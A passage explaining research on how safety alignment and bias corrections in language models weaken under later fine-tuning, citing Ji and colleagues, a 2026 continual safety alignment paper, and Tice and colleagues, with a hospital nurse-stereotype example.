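Ji and colleagues report this pattern in experiments. When they fine-tuned aligned models further, performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones. It also suggests that new examples are most likely to trigger a return to pretrained behaviour when they differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted,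 so a developer might be able to screen for them.

Training a model on bad examples is a harsh test, and most companies have no reason to do it. Ji and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the effects of safety training. But these experiments concern alignment in general, so they don't establish whether a corrected stereotype about nurses would return after a hospital fine-tuned the model on its own records. The hospital could find out by repeating the bias tests after fine-tuning.

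The theorem applies whether people or models supplied the post-training data. The amount of data matters, which would favour AI feedback because it is cheaper to collect. The theory also suggests that corrections should last longer if developers put them in the pretraining text. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of adding documents about well-behaved AI systems survived post-training, but they did not test social biases.
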